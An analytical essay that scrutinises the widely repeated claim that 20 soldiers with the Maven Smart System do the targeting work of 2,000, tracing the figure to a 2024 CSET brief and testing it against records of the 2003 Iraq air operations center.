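# The claim that 20 soldiers with Maven can do the targeting work of 2,000

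## The claim and where it comes from

The Maven Smart System is software that the US military uses to gather sensor data on one map, mark possible targets and pass strike requests along for approval. The data company Palantir built most of it. Since 2024, executives, officials and journalists have said that 20 people with the software can do targeting work that took 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The claim comes from one paragraph of *Building the Tech Coalition*, a policy brief by Emelia Probasco that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, published in August 2024.

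Probasco wrote that, with the Maven Smart System, the XVIII Airborne Corps had "demonstrated an ability to match the performance" of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, Operation Iraqi Freedom. The corps is the Army's rapid-reaction headquarters at Fort Bragg, North Carolina. A targeting cell is the group in a headquarters that turns reports of possible targets into approved strikes. The Iraq cell handled "time-critical" targets, which move or vanish if the strike comes late, and Probasco described it as "widely viewed as the most efficient in U.S. military history". According to Probasco, the corps's cell had "roughly 20 people", while the Iraq cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

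The comparison describes the two groups differently. Twenty people worked in the corps's cell, while the 2,000 are people whose work benefited the older cell. Probasco does not say who they were or whether they belonged to that cell, and she does not define "performance". "An ability to match" is also a weaker claim than having done the same job, because a team can match a benchmark in an exercise without having done the work in a war.

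The wording shifts in the brief's conclusion to "efficiency" comparable to the best in recent history, with "two thousand fewer staff". Efficiency can't mean output per person here, because 20 people with the same output per person as 2,000 would do a hundredth of the work. Probasco presumably means speed, or the number of targets handled, but doesn't specify.

### From a satellite picture to a strike

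The software came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to have AI pick out objects in drone footage. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the programme, Kraus (2026) writes that special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. Google, an early contractor, left after its employees protested. A prototype display from Palantir grew into the Maven Smart System, and in 2020 the corps began testing whether it could help directly with targeting.

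Probasco breaks that work into six steps. Soldiers identify possible targets, locate them, filter out those they cannot lawfully strike, prioritize the rest, assign each to a unit that can hit it, and fire.

In the first step, computer-vision algorithms scan satellite and drone images and highlight objects of interest. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a yellow box appearing on the user's screen, which a human analyst has to review and validate. To help locate objects, the software puts data from many kinds of sensor and the positions of friendly forces on a single map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed its copy from 179 data sources in 2024.

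The middle steps depend more on people. The map can show where civilians are, but neither Probasco nor CSIS describes a function that determines whether a strike is lawful, and commanders choose the targets. At the fifth step, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or launchers that could make the strike, and the user compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The system then sends the request to whoever must approve it, and on to the unit that fires. Analysts can store their damage assessments in the same system afterwards.

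That is the 2026 version of Maven. Probasco's shorter description of the version the corps used in its exercises covers the sensor data, the image recognition and the approval workflow, but not the ranking of weapons. CSIS notes that features still in development in 2024 have since become widely used.

Such software would save labour by replacing manual work. Probasco writes that without it, Army artillery staffs had no easy access to satellite images, and the firing process was manual and prone to error. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that people used to move detections by hand across "about eight or nine systems". Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said in an interview that gathering the data took 97 percent of the time and analysing it 3 percent. He was not reporting a time study, but his figures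 give a sense of scale. If the software took over all of the gathering, the work would take about one thirty-third of the hours, so a hundredfold saving would also require savings elsewhere.

The corps developed and tested the system in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. The series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps's headquarters and now takes place three times a year, according to the Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*. Probasco writes that the exercises start with simple simulations and work up to live rounds against practice targets, while developers revise the software in 90-day cycles. In a test in the summer of 2020, an AI program picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images, soldiers confirmed the choice, and a rocket launcher destroyed it. Bloomberg Businessweek,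 excerpted in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven*, called this the first time American soldiers had struck a target that an AI program had located and identified.

Sean Benson, a senior imagery technician with the corps, said during a December 2025 round of Scarlet Dragon that it is "not an exercise with defined timelines or deliverables". People try things and keep what works. If the earlier rounds ran the same way, they were well suited to improving software, but a controlled comparison with 2003 would have been difficult.

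### The evidence behind the sentence

Probasco's team mainly wanted to learn how the corps got the software built, and measuring how well it worked was secondary. Between June 2023 and February 2024, the researchers interviewed current and former members of the corps, officials in the Pentagon's intelligence office, and contractors. They attended one interim development exercise, in June 2023, where they saw company engineers working alongside the troops. They also used press reports, contract announcements and a commercial database of companies. Probasco attributes no quotations to the interviewees, to protect their privacy.

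These methods suit the brief's main subjects of leadership, contracting and relations between soldiers and software firms. But unless someone supplied figures, they are a poor way to compare a headquarters with another from twenty years earlier.

A measured result could well exist. The research was a joint project of CSET, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and the corps itself, under a memorandum of understanding. In the acknowledgements, Probasco thanks the corps because it "shared data from the MSS system" and let the team into training events. She lists no payment from the corps. There are other signs that people were measuring performance. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps when the work began, judged the developers by targeting efficiency rather than software milestones, and the MORSE Corporation, a contractor, ran continuous tests and evaluations.

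None of the shared data appears in the brief. The staffing comparison has no endnote, though the paragraph before it has one for a journalist's phrase about satellite data. Probasco names no exercise in which the corps matched the 2003 cell, and gives no date, method or table of results. Even the shared data could support only half of the comparison. Records from 2020s software might show how many people in the corps's cell logged in and how many targets they processed, but they cannot show how many people staffed a targeting cell in 2003. That number must have come from another document or someone's memory, and the brief gives no indication which.

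There are fair reasons for some of this silence. Probasco says that the details of the system and its use are "not our focus, nor are they appropriate to publish here", because the military still relies on it. A table of targets processed per hour, with the sensors and error rates, would help an adversary work out how fast it must move to survive. The secrecy also comes from the government rather than from Probasco. Kraus notes that the government has for years exempted Project Maven from freedom-of-information requests and that the project's budget is classified.

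Secrecy does not explain all of the brief's omissions, though. In the month the brief came out, Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, told a conference in Georgia that passing a target digitally from sensor to shooter had taken 743 minutes in the first Scarlet Dragon and now took less than one. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reported both figures. If the corps could release those, it is hard to see what sensitive information a one-line definition of "match" or a citation for a headcount from 2003 would have revealed.

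The people who supplied the information also had a stake in it. Probasco particularly thanks Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on the system and gave multiple interviews. CSET (2024) put him on a panel with Palantir's chief technology officer at the brief's launch event. None of this is improper, and it would be difficult to study a military system without the people who run it. But it means the published staffing ratio is close to the corps's account of its own success, relayed by a researcher who had seen more than she could print.

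The staffing ratio can be traced back only as far as Probasco. Bloomberg often gets credit for it too, because of articles Manson wrote there in February 2024, but the citations do not support this. Probasco cites Manson's Businessweek article once, for a soldier's blunt early verdict that the AI did not work. The opening that OODA Loop excerpts covers the 2020 rocket test and recent strikes in the Middle East, but does not compare staff numbers. Other writers credit Bloomberg with a figure for how fast a single officer can work with the software, which is a different claim.

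### What the retellings added

Other accounts almost immediately counted the 2,000 as members of the cell. CSET's website summary described matching the best "artillery firing efficiency" in recent history with "nearly two thousand fewer soldiers". Probasco's paragraph refers to people and staff members, not soldiers, and does not describe the 2003 cell as an artillery operation. That same August, Army Times reported that the older cell "used more than 2,000 staffers". The change from "benefitted from" to "used" matters because a cell can benefit from the work of people it doesn't employ, such as weather forecasters, or pilots and analysts elsewhere.

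Palantir went further in November 2024, telling investors that the software let the corps match "a 2,000 staff targeting cell" with one of "roughly only 20 people today" (MarketBeat, *Palantir Technologies Q3 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2024). This wording gives the cell itself 2,000 members and makes an exercise result sound like routine practice. The next sentence of the call was about a new five-year contract to extend the system across the armed forces. The headline of The Stack's *Palantir says AI means Pentagon can use 20 people instead of 2000* also dropped the corps and applied the ratio to the whole Pentagon. By 2026, Tech Brew was calling the 2,000 "intelligence analysts" and had moved the 20 from a training ground in North Carolina to the war in Iran.

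Other writers changed the basis of the comparison between the two groups. Probasco wrote of "performance", but Army Times wrote that the corps managed "the same workload", which implies as many targets over as wide an area. Vision of Humanity (2026), an Institute for Economics and Peace site, likewise says 20 soldiers handle a workload "equivalent to that managed by 2,000 personnel". It probably took this from Army Times, directly or through others, because both articles give the Army's goal as 1,000 "tactical decisions" an hour, and that phrase is not in Probasco's brief. Probasco writes of "one thousand high-quality decisions" and presents them as a hope.

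According to The Decoder's summary, a Wall Street Journal article says the 2,000 worked in Iraq on "the same task" and that the corps had matched "its own record". Probasco never says that the 2003 cell belonged to the corps. The Decoder also reports that the Journal "confirms" the Georgetown figure, but the Journal cites Probasco for it, so the original figure and its confirmation come from the same source.

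The claim has gained authority as others have repeated it. CSIS quotes Probasco's paragraph word for word, which few others do, but introduces it as the most striking public "measure" of the system's productivity gains, drawn from an "assessment" of its impact in the 2023–2024 Scarlet Dragon exercises. A reader would picture an evaluation with results. The dates are not in Probasco's paragraph either. They fit the months of the interviews, so CSIS may have inferred them from those. *Beyond Targeting*, a later CSET report on AI for ammunition supply and air planning, also builds on the figure, using what the corps "achieved for the fires process" as the standard for improvements elsewhere.

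Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the most senior official to repeat the claim, also strengthened it. He was then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the military and had taken over part of Project Maven. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) told an industry audience that the corps had managed to "match and even exceed" the 2003 cell, which "had more than two thousand people". He gave part of the credit to NGA Maven, his agency's own tool. According to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025), NGA Maven analyses imagery, while Palantir's Maven Smart System combines it with every other kind of source.

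Whitworth may have based the word "exceed" on newer results, which he was in a position to know about, but he gave none. Much of the passage follows Probasco closely. She wrote that the corps "achieved this milestone", and he said "our team achieved that milestone". A few sentences later he used her line about choosing and dismissing targets. He had also spoken at the brief's launch nine months earlier. His speech lends the ratio some support because a senior official publicly endorsed it, but it doesn't provide a second measurement.

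O'Callaghan, who led the work, has given a smaller number. According to the Ukrainian site Hvylya, summarising an Economist investigation in March 2026, he said on a podcast that planners using the system had needed only a tenth as many people to prepare a campaign the size of the Iraq War, and that the system had improved since. Hvylya links the finding to a classified study that had recently come to light. Planning a war and chasing fleeting targets are different jobs, so a tenfold saving in staff for one does not rule out a hundredfold saving for the other.

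## Who is counted in the 2,000 and in the 20

On 21 March 2003, the day the main bombing of Iraq began, 1,966 people were working in the air operations center at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, up from 672 before the war. The center planned and directed all air activity over Iraq, and the cell that handled targets that might soon move or disappear was one small part of it. The 1,966 figure comes from the U.S. Air Force's *Operation IRAQI FREEDOM* (2003), a tally that the American air commander, Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, issued on 30 April.

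Probasco's "more than two thousand" probably comes from the 1,966, which is close to it. Her verb also fits, since a cell "benefits" from the headquarters around it. But this is an inference, because the paragraph with her comparison does not mention an air operations center, and no known document connects the two figures. The 1,966 is also less than 2,000, though the staff may have grown after the first day of bombing, or someone may have rounded up from memory. Closeness alone is weak evidence, because the tally has other numbers of about this size, such as the 1,857 Air Force people deployed for command and control.

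### What the center's staff did

Most of the center's work had little to do with fleeting targets. *The CAOC Primer* (Shoupe, 2014), written by a retired colonel, describes how such a headquarters divides its labour. A strategy division looks two days or more ahead. A plans division writes the air tasking order, the daily schedule that gives each aircraft its mission, and an operations division runs the current day's order. An intelligence division follows the enemy and prepares targets, while an air mobility division arranges transport flights, refuelling and the evacuation of patients. Lawyers, weather forecasters, airspace managers and liaison officers from the other services work alongside them. The primer is a general guide, so the 2003 center may have differed in detail.

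The tally shows how much of this work there was in 2003. Over 30 days, coalition aircraft flew 41,404 sorties, or individual flights. Adding up the figures for each service gives 9,064 sorties by tankers and 7,676 by transport aircraft, together about 40 percent of the total. The center also managed an estimated 1,200 airspace restrictions a day and kept aircraft out of the way of cruise missiles. Its search and rescue staff ran 55 missions. Weather cancelled or spoiled 1,502 sorties, and someone had to deal with the effects on the day's schedule.

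Some of this work helped the targeting cell indirectly, because a bomber can't divert to a new target without enough fuel and a clear route. But nobody claims that the corps's 20 people took over scheduling tankers or evacuating the wounded, so a saving in targeting staff should not include the people who did those jobs.

The center's later history also suggests that its size depended on much more than targeting. By 2007 it had moved to another Gulf state and was running air operations over Iraq and Afghanistan, where American forces were now fighting insurgents. *Room With a View* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2007) reported about 1,300 people at the center, two-thirds of the 2003 number. At one morning briefing, the staff reported 42 requests for close air support across the region the previous day. The aircraft under the center's control might also carry 1,000 tons of freight and 3,000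 passengers in a day.

### The cell of 25

Orban gave a separate Air Force figure for the targeting cell, calling it a "25-person team" in *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an article by the air command's public affairs office. The Air Force used "time-sensitive" for the targets that Probasco calls "time-critical".

The team's members came from all the American services and from allied forces, and they handled targets that were not in the day's plan. Someone might call from the United States asking for a location to be struck within 45 minutes, or a pilot might report enemy forces and request permission to attack. The team then had to identify the target, check where friendly troops were, and choose a weapon and a way to deliver it. After approval, one of its officers contacted forces in the field directly.

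These people already had software. Lieutenant Colonel Gary Backes, who worked in the cell, showed Orban a mobile radar truck near Baghdad on his computer. He could call up satellite photographs, maps, lists of the aircraft in the air and inventories of weapons with a few clicks. The cell's programs included the Automated Deep Operations Coordination System. Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer in the XVIII Airborne Corps, writes in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* that the corps does not use the later joint version of that program because that version cannot process the increased streams of data. The Maven Smart System may well be a large improvement, but earlier software was already doing part of the job in 2003.

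If the 2,000 refers to the whole center, the published ratio compares a headquarters with a cell. Dividing 1,966 by 20 gives about 98, which is the claimed hundredfold gain. The 2003 cell had 25 people, so by that count the corps saved five people, a ratio of 1.25.

It is unclear whether the 25 were one shift or the whole team. *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003) quotes the team's senior sergeant as saying that the team was estimating the risk to civilians "around the clock" in the first two weeks, which implies at least two shifts. If each shift had 25 people, the team had 50 people with two shifts or 75 with three, and its ratio to the 20 rises to 2.5 or 3.75 to 1. If the 25 were the whole team, split over two shifts, only 12 or 13 were on duty at a time.

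Probasco's 20 is ambiguous in the same way. An exercise cell may not have needed a night shift, in which case all 20 worked at the same time. But the 1,966 looks like a full roster. If those people worked two equal shifts, about 983 would have been at work at once, and even the comparison with the whole center would fall to 49 to 1.

### What the 25 could not do alone

A good defence of the larger number is that the 25 depended on many other people. They needed others to collect and interpret images, and Orban writes that they worked with the center's other planners before any attack was approved. If the Maven Smart System now does much of that work, counting only the 25 would leave out the labour it saves.

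Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Iraqi File* (2003) describes a strike that shows how the claim could be true. Staff Sergeant Brandy Hudson, an imagery analyst at Langley Air Force Base in Virginia, was looking at pictures of an Iraqi airfield when she noticed an anti-aircraft missile system that had not been in pictures taken five hours earlier. Someone at Langley telephoned the targeting cell in Saudi Arabia, and a fighter destroyed the system less than an hour after Hudson had spotted it. She had spent nearly four months studying for this kind of work. Software could do some of her searching by highlighting military equipment in new images, and it could replace the phone call by sending the finding straight to the cell.

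Probasco's account of the manual work the system replaces also supports this defence. Easier access to satellite images and help with matching munitions to targets could save time for people outside the targeting cell.

This is a reason to use a number above 25, but it doesn't justify 2,000. Hudson was in Virginia, so she would not have been among the 1,966 in Saudi Arabia. Other analysts worked at Ramstein in Germany and at Beale and Nellis in the western United States. The center's headcount therefore omits some people whose work the software might replace and includes many whose work it doesn't affect. A better count would include the analysts at Langley and leave out most of the people arranging transport flights.

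Nobody has published such a count, and the tally doesn't break down the 1,966 by job. If, for example, a tenth of the center's staff, including the cell itself, worked on fleeting targets, that would be about 197 people, or roughly 10 for each of the corps's 20. Software that replaced the other 177 would still have saved a great deal of labour, but only about a tenth as much as people usually claim. Adding the analysts outside Saudi Arabia would raise the number.

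### The people behind the 20

The corps's cell also relies on people whom the published comparison leaves out. Someone has to check what the image-recognition algorithms mark. Chabrier-Montijo writes that in the corps, an artillery intelligence officer and imagery analysts do this, working from the commander's list of priorities. By accepting or rejecting detections, the analysts also help developers improve the next version.

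Chabrier-Montijo says the algorithms are "not a replacement for Geospatial Intelligence Analysts". They save analysts from searching a whole image by eye. Some of these analysts may be among Probasco's 20, but Probasco gives no breakdown. The Army Research Lab and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which collect results from the exercises to improve the models, have their own staff.

The corps also needs other people to carry out its strikes. In an exercise in January 2023, its cell sent targets to an artillery brigade at Nellis, Nevada, which fired live rounds. It passed another target through an air operations center, and a B-52 bomber dropped live weapons on a range at Fort Liberty. This may not have been the exercise behind Probasco's comparison, but in at least one of the corps's showpiece strikes, the 20 relied on an air operations center, and the 2,000 seem to be the entire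 staff of such a center.

At least 21 software and AI firms also took part in the development, by Probasco's count, and her interviewees suggested there may have been as many as 70. One contractor, ECS Federal, had the job of finding these firms and bringing them into the project. Palantir's engineers worked with the corps at its home base and went with it on several deployments abroad. At the exercises, company engineers taught soldiers to use the system and collected their complaints about it. People also have to label the pictures that image-recognition models learn from.

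It would be unfair to add all of these people to the 20. Once developers have written a program, hundreds of headquarters can use it without anyone rewriting it for each target. Nobody counts the developers of the 2003 cell's software in the 2,000 either. The engineers at the exercises are a harder case. If the soldiers could have run the system without them, they were trainers and shouldn't be counted; otherwise, they were part of the crew. It isn't clear from Probasco's account which they were.

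A fair comparison could count only the people in the targeting cell, which gives about 25 for 2003 and about 20 for the corps, subject to the uncertainty about shifts. Or it could count everyone whose work a strike requires on the day, including image analysts, airspace planners, pilots and gunners. Both totals would then be large, and neither is public. The hundredfold gain appears only if one uses the wider count for 2003 and the narrower one for the corps.

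Even under the wide rule, the corps might need far fewer analysts per target than the 2003 cell did, as one would expect if the software works as its users describe. Showing this would require counting the hours that people in each organisation spent on each target, wherever they worked.

### An Army cell and an air force cell

Comparing 25 with 20 is also difficult because the two cells belong to different kinds of headquarters. An Army corps usually fights in one part of a war. Its fires cell, the group that coordinates its artillery and other strikes, works mainly for the ground troops in that area and asks the air force when it needs aircraft. The 2003 cell watched an area about 500 miles wide and 700 miles long, and could redirect aircraft from several services and countries.

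Backes gave Orban the example of a B-1 bomber that was ordered to strike an Iraqi leadership target on its way home from a planned mission. It had bombs left after that strike, and when Republican Guard troops attacked American soldiers, the crew worked with the soldiers and the cell to bomb the Iraqi positions. The cell also had to weigh the danger to civilians in each strike. When the estimate was high, Stutz reports, the decision could go up as far as the secretary of defense. The corps may have practised equally difficult cases, but Probasco doesn't say so.

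A closer match would be an Army corps in the same war. V Corps, which led the Army's advance on Baghdad, had a fires cell at its main headquarters in 2003. In an after-action report excerpted by StrategyPage (2024), the 3rd Infantry Division describes sending lists of targets for aircraft to strike to this cell. The division used spreadsheets, email and the same coordination program as the air force cell, and aimed to submit its requests at least four days ahead. Much of the air war's targeting came from requests of this kind. According to the U.S. Air Force tally, the ground command nominated 17,613 of the 30,542 aim points (the individual spots where weapons are aimed), or about 58 percent.

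Those were mostly planned strikes, so V Corps would be an imperfect comparison for a cell that handles fleeting targets. But its staff did the same broad job as the XVIII Airborne Corps's cell, at the same level of the Army, with the software of 2003. No headcount for V Corps's fires cell appears to be public. If the Army still has the staffing records, they would be a better starting point than the figure of 2,000.

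## What it means to match the 2003 cell

Even if the headcount is correct, the staffing ratio is only meaningful if the corps's 20 people did the job as well as the 2003 cell did. Probasco doesn't specify what "match the performance" means. It could mean handling as many targets per hour, taking no longer to get from detecting a target to striking it, identifying targets as correctly, or doing as much damage to the enemy's war effort.

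CSET's *Beyond Targeting*, which Probasco co-wrote in 2026, is slightly more specific. It dates the achievement to 2022 and credits a joint analysis with the Johns Hopkins laboratory for showing that the staff needed for "the targeting cycle" fell from 2,000 to 20. That identifies the kind of work, but not how much of it the corps did or how well. The report also calls planning air strikes "significantly more complex" than the Army's targeting, which mostly concerns artillery and missiles. The 2003 cell worked outside the regular daily plan, but it struck with aircraft, so it faced some of that complexity.

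### Volume

The U.S. Air Force counted 156 missions against time-sensitive targets in the 720 hours from 19 March to 18 April 2003. Commanders reserved that label for three kinds of target: suspected weapons of mass destruction (102 missions), Iraqi leaders (50) and terrorists (4). They also redirected aircraft already in the air for another 686 missions against "dynamic" targets, which were highly mobile or otherwise important. The two categories total 842 missions, about 28 a day or 1.2 an hour.

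A team could easily match this rate in an exercise, where the organisers can supply as many targets as they like. Striking four practice targets in three hours would beat it. But the rate is a poor measure of how fast the 2003 cell could work, because the cell could only act when someone spotted a suitable target and an aircraft was available.

The tally is also an imperfect record of the cell's workload. It leaves out reports that the cell examined and rejected, and a monthly average doesn't show the busiest hours. One mission may have hit several targets. The cell also may not have run every dynamic mission, since the tally records only that commanders could attack such targets with "the same tools".

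The better evidence on volume comes from the war in Ukraine. In The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI* (2026), Manson says that soldiers from the corps went to Wiesbaden, Germany, and used the Maven Smart System to find Russian positions in Ukraine. On the busiest day of 2022, the Americans passed 267 "points of interest" to the Ukrainians. That is more than nine times the daily average of 2003, and CSET now says the match with the 2003 cell also happened in 2022.

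However, this compares a peak with an average, and the Americans did only part of the job. They didn't call the locations targets, to avoid becoming direct participants in the war. The Ukrainians had to decide whether to strike and with what. Manson doesn't say how many Americans it took to produce the 267.

### Time from detection to strike

The corps has published a large gain in speed, but measured it against its own earlier performance rather than the 2003 cell's. Cogbill's figure of 743 minutes, more than 12 hours, is how long the corps took to pass a target from sensor to shooter in the first Scarlet Dragon. The corps has since cut that to less than one minute. In the 2003 strike that began with an analyst in Virginia, a fighter destroyed the missile system less than an hour after she noticed it. That was probably one of the cell's quicker strikes, but it suggests that the corps started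 well behind the cell and had to catch up before it could do better.

Cogbill's figure also covers only the passing of the message, whereas the hour in 2003 included a phone call, a decision and a flight. Chabrier-Montijo claims more broadly, in an article for the Field Artillery Association, that the new technologies cut the whole life of a target "from days to minutes". If that is right, the corps may well match the older cell's speed, but he doesn't say when that period starts and ends. The time also depends heavily on the weapon, since a rocket launcher already in range can hit a target within minutes, while a bomber may first have to cross the country.

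### Practice targets and real ones

A decommissioned tank on a firing range stays where the organisers put it. They know what it is, and they have already cleared the area of civilians. A real enemy moves, hides under cover, uses decoys and parks near houses. Bloomberg's *Inside Project Maven, the US Military’s Mysterious AI Project* (2024) notes that an adversary could also fool an algorithm or secretly alter its training data. Jamming can cut the link to a drone or a launcher. The corps may have practised against some of these problems, but no public evidence shows that the match with the 2003 cell included them.

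The effect of a strike is even harder to test in an exercise, and the 2003 cell is an odd standard for it. The largest group of the cell's time-sensitive missions targeted weapons of mass destruction, but American inspectors later concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of them. Some of those missions may have hit missiles that could have carried such weapons. Fifty missions targeted Iraq's leaders, but Saddam Hussein survived them all, and American soldiers captured him that December. People who regard the cell as the most efficient in American history are presumably thinking of its speed.

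A cell could match or beat the 2003 cell on every count of targets and still contribute less to winning. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Bateman, a former Pentagon official, recalls that the Pentagon let body counts stand in for success in past wars. Manson warns against assuming that a high number of struck targets is all a commander needs.

### The other published gains

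Several other figures have been given for the software's benefits, all different. In February 2024, Manson reported in Bloomberg Businessweek that a targeting officer could sign off on 80 targets an hour with the software, against 30 without it. That makes one person 2.7 times as fast at one step. If everyone in a targeting organisation sped up by that much, 20 people could do the work of 53.

Apart from Probasco's ratio, the only figure about staff numbers is O'Callaghan's tenfold saving in planning a war. It comes from a classified study that he described on a recent podcast, according to The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* (March 2026). That saving would reduce 2,000 people to 200, not 20. But campaign planners work through thousands of mostly fixed targets in advance, and the saving could be larger or smaller for targets that appear without warning.

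The Economist does not name the podcast. O'Callaghan discussed the system on a podcast from War Room, the Army War College's online journal, but that was in February 2025, so the remark may come from a later interview. Because the study is classified, outsiders cannot check how it counted the planners or whether the smaller staff actually planned such an operation.

A third set of figures comes from an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, whom Manson quotes in her 2026 book. According to CSIS's summary, image recognition made targeting ten times as fast, and large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, sped it up by a further five times. The Verge reports that the United States went from hitting fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000 with image recognition, and then to as many as 5,000 with large language models.

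Sources also differ on whether the targets are processed or hit. GZERO Media (2026) reports that the system could "process" 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them, while *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the book, says that America can "identify and hit" 5,000. Processing a target is much easier than hitting it, which takes a weapon and a way to deliver it. All these figures describe what a whole military can do in a day, with an unstated number of people.

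A tenfold gain from image recognition and a fivefold gain from language models multiply to fifty. If the same staff could produce fifty times the output, the original amount of work would need 40 people instead of 2,000. That is fairly close to 20, but the timing is wrong. According to CSIS, Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the military's classified networks, and Palantir announced that partnership in November 2024, three months after Probasco's brief. Language models can hardly explain a result from 2022 or early 2024, which leaves only the tenfold gain from image recognition.

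Multiplying that tenfold gain in speed by O'Callaghan's tenfold saving in staff to get a hundredfold gain would probably count the same improvement twice. If planners need fewer colleagues because the software finds targets faster, the saving results from the speed and is not a separate gain.

Faster targeting also doesn't necessarily save staff. Suppose a strike request waits 11 hours for an officer, who then spends ten minutes on it. Software that delivers the request instantly and puts it at the top of the screen removes the wait, but the officer still spends ten minutes on it. Other changes save labour without a proportionate gain in speed. Manson told The Verge that the corps had people at six key steps of the process and that AI reduced this to two, the decision to act and the action itself. If each step had needed the same number of people, removing four would have cut the staff by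 two-thirds, a threefold gain, though the software could also have saved work within the remaining steps.

Some descriptions imply far more than a hundredfold gain. A former NATO general told The Economist that work which once took "dozens of people tens of hours" could come down to two minutes. If 24 people each worked 20 hours, for example, the task took 480 hours of labour. Even if all 24 were still needed for the two minutes, it would now take 48 minutes of labour, a 600-fold reduction. He was presumably describing a task that suits the software especially well.

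These figures neither refute nor support the claim. A hundredfold saving in one organisation is compatible with a 2.7-fold gain at one desk and a tenfold saving in planning. But each figure measures something other than the claimed saving, and the two that come closest to measuring labour are well below a hundred.

### Correct identification

*Point, click, destroy* recounts that the early image-recognition software labelled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia in 2017 and mistook trees for people in Afghanistan a year later. It also had successes. Just before one drone strike, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into view. When the team later ran the same video through Maven, the software detected him in less than a second.

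The best-known accuracy figures come from Bloomberg, where Manson reported in early 2024 that people at the XVIII Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank about 84 percent of the time, while Maven managed closer to 60 percent. Experts told Manson that Maven's figure could fall to 30 percent when snow or cloud appeared in the image, or when the software was looking for a new type of object. Later accounts, including Tech Brew's and *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, apply the percentages to "objects" in general, not only tanks.

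The percentages probably mean the share of real tanks that each found, though they could also mean the share of labels that were right. On the first reading, a cell could match the 2003 cell in the number of tanks it finds but miss a larger share of the tanks in the images it searches. Suppose an area contains 1,000 tanks, spread evenly over many images, and analysts have time to search only a tenth of the images by eye. They find 84 tanks. Software that scans every image marks 600, and if the analysts confirm 84 percent of those, the team finds 504. That is six times as many, but the team has missed about half of the tanks in the images it searched, compared with 16 percent for analysts working alone.

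In practice, the analysts might confirm more than 84 percent, since the software would have shown them where to look. They would also have to dismiss false alarms. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after the system's introduction in Ukraine, it was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. At that rate, an area ten kilometres on each side would yield 1,000. If each took five seconds to dismiss, an analyst would need 83 minutes to clear them all, and new images would bring more.

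Accuracy also depends on where the software is used. The same review reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly on snow and on tanks that had lost their turrets. Engineers retrained the algorithms on new satellite images, and Bloomberg reports that the system went through more than 50 rounds of improvement in ten months. Probasco writes that soldiers switched off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had declined. People then have to search the images themselves again, so a staffing ratio from a clear day in North Carolina may not hold in a Ukrainian winter.

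Recognising an object is only part of identifying a target. In 1999, the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because, by its own account, a map mislabelled the building. Manson told The Verge that someone had worried about the target and tried to call, but couldn't reach anyone in time. Software that connects several databases might have flagged the conflict between an old map and a newer one, but it might also have sent the wrong location to the aircraft sooner.

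The software has probably become more accurate since 2024. CSIS writes that, by all accounts, its performance has improved dramatically, and an officer told The Economist that such tools tend to be better than a harried analyst at spotting civilian objects. Neither source gives an error rate. Journalists covering the Iran war in 2026 still used the figures from 2024. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on the system's performance in the war. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute at New York University, writes that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI "remain untested".

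### A thousand decisions an hour

No public record shows that the corps has reached the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, though the goal sometimes appears next to the staffing ratio as if it were another result. The goal also counts decisions, not strikes. Probasco defines it as "choosing and dismissing targets", so a unit that looked at 1,000 possible targets in an hour and rejected 990 would meet it. Army Times reported the goal in a headline about small teams that could "probe" 1,000 targets an hour.

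A thousand decisions an hour is one every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people split them evenly, each person has 72 seconds per decision. An officer who signs off on 80 targets an hour spends 45 seconds on each, so the pace is less demanding than it sounds. Thirteen officers working at that rate could reach the goal, while the older rate of 30 an hour would require 34. But with 13 people signing off on targets, the remaining seven would have to do the rest of the cell's work.

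Probasco specifies "high-quality" decisions, and 72 seconds is little time to check an image, the position of friendly troops and the danger to civilians. But 72 seconds is an average. If 900 of the 1,000 decisions were obvious false alarms that took five seconds each, one person would have more than 11 minutes for each of the other 100.

It would be more worrying if people approved targets as quickly as they dismissed false alarms. GZERO Media relays Manson's account of an Army targeter, at first a sceptic, who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target. If people accept nearly every target, their review adds little and the cell is only about as accurate as its software.

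### What would settle the comparison

Historical records could settle part of the question. For the 2003 cell, they would need to show how many possible targets it considered, rejected and approved, and when targets were detected, approved and struck. For the corps, the software's logs should contain much of the same information. Both sets of records would need to be supplemented with a later check of what was actually at each location and a count of the hours people worked on each case, including people outside the cell.

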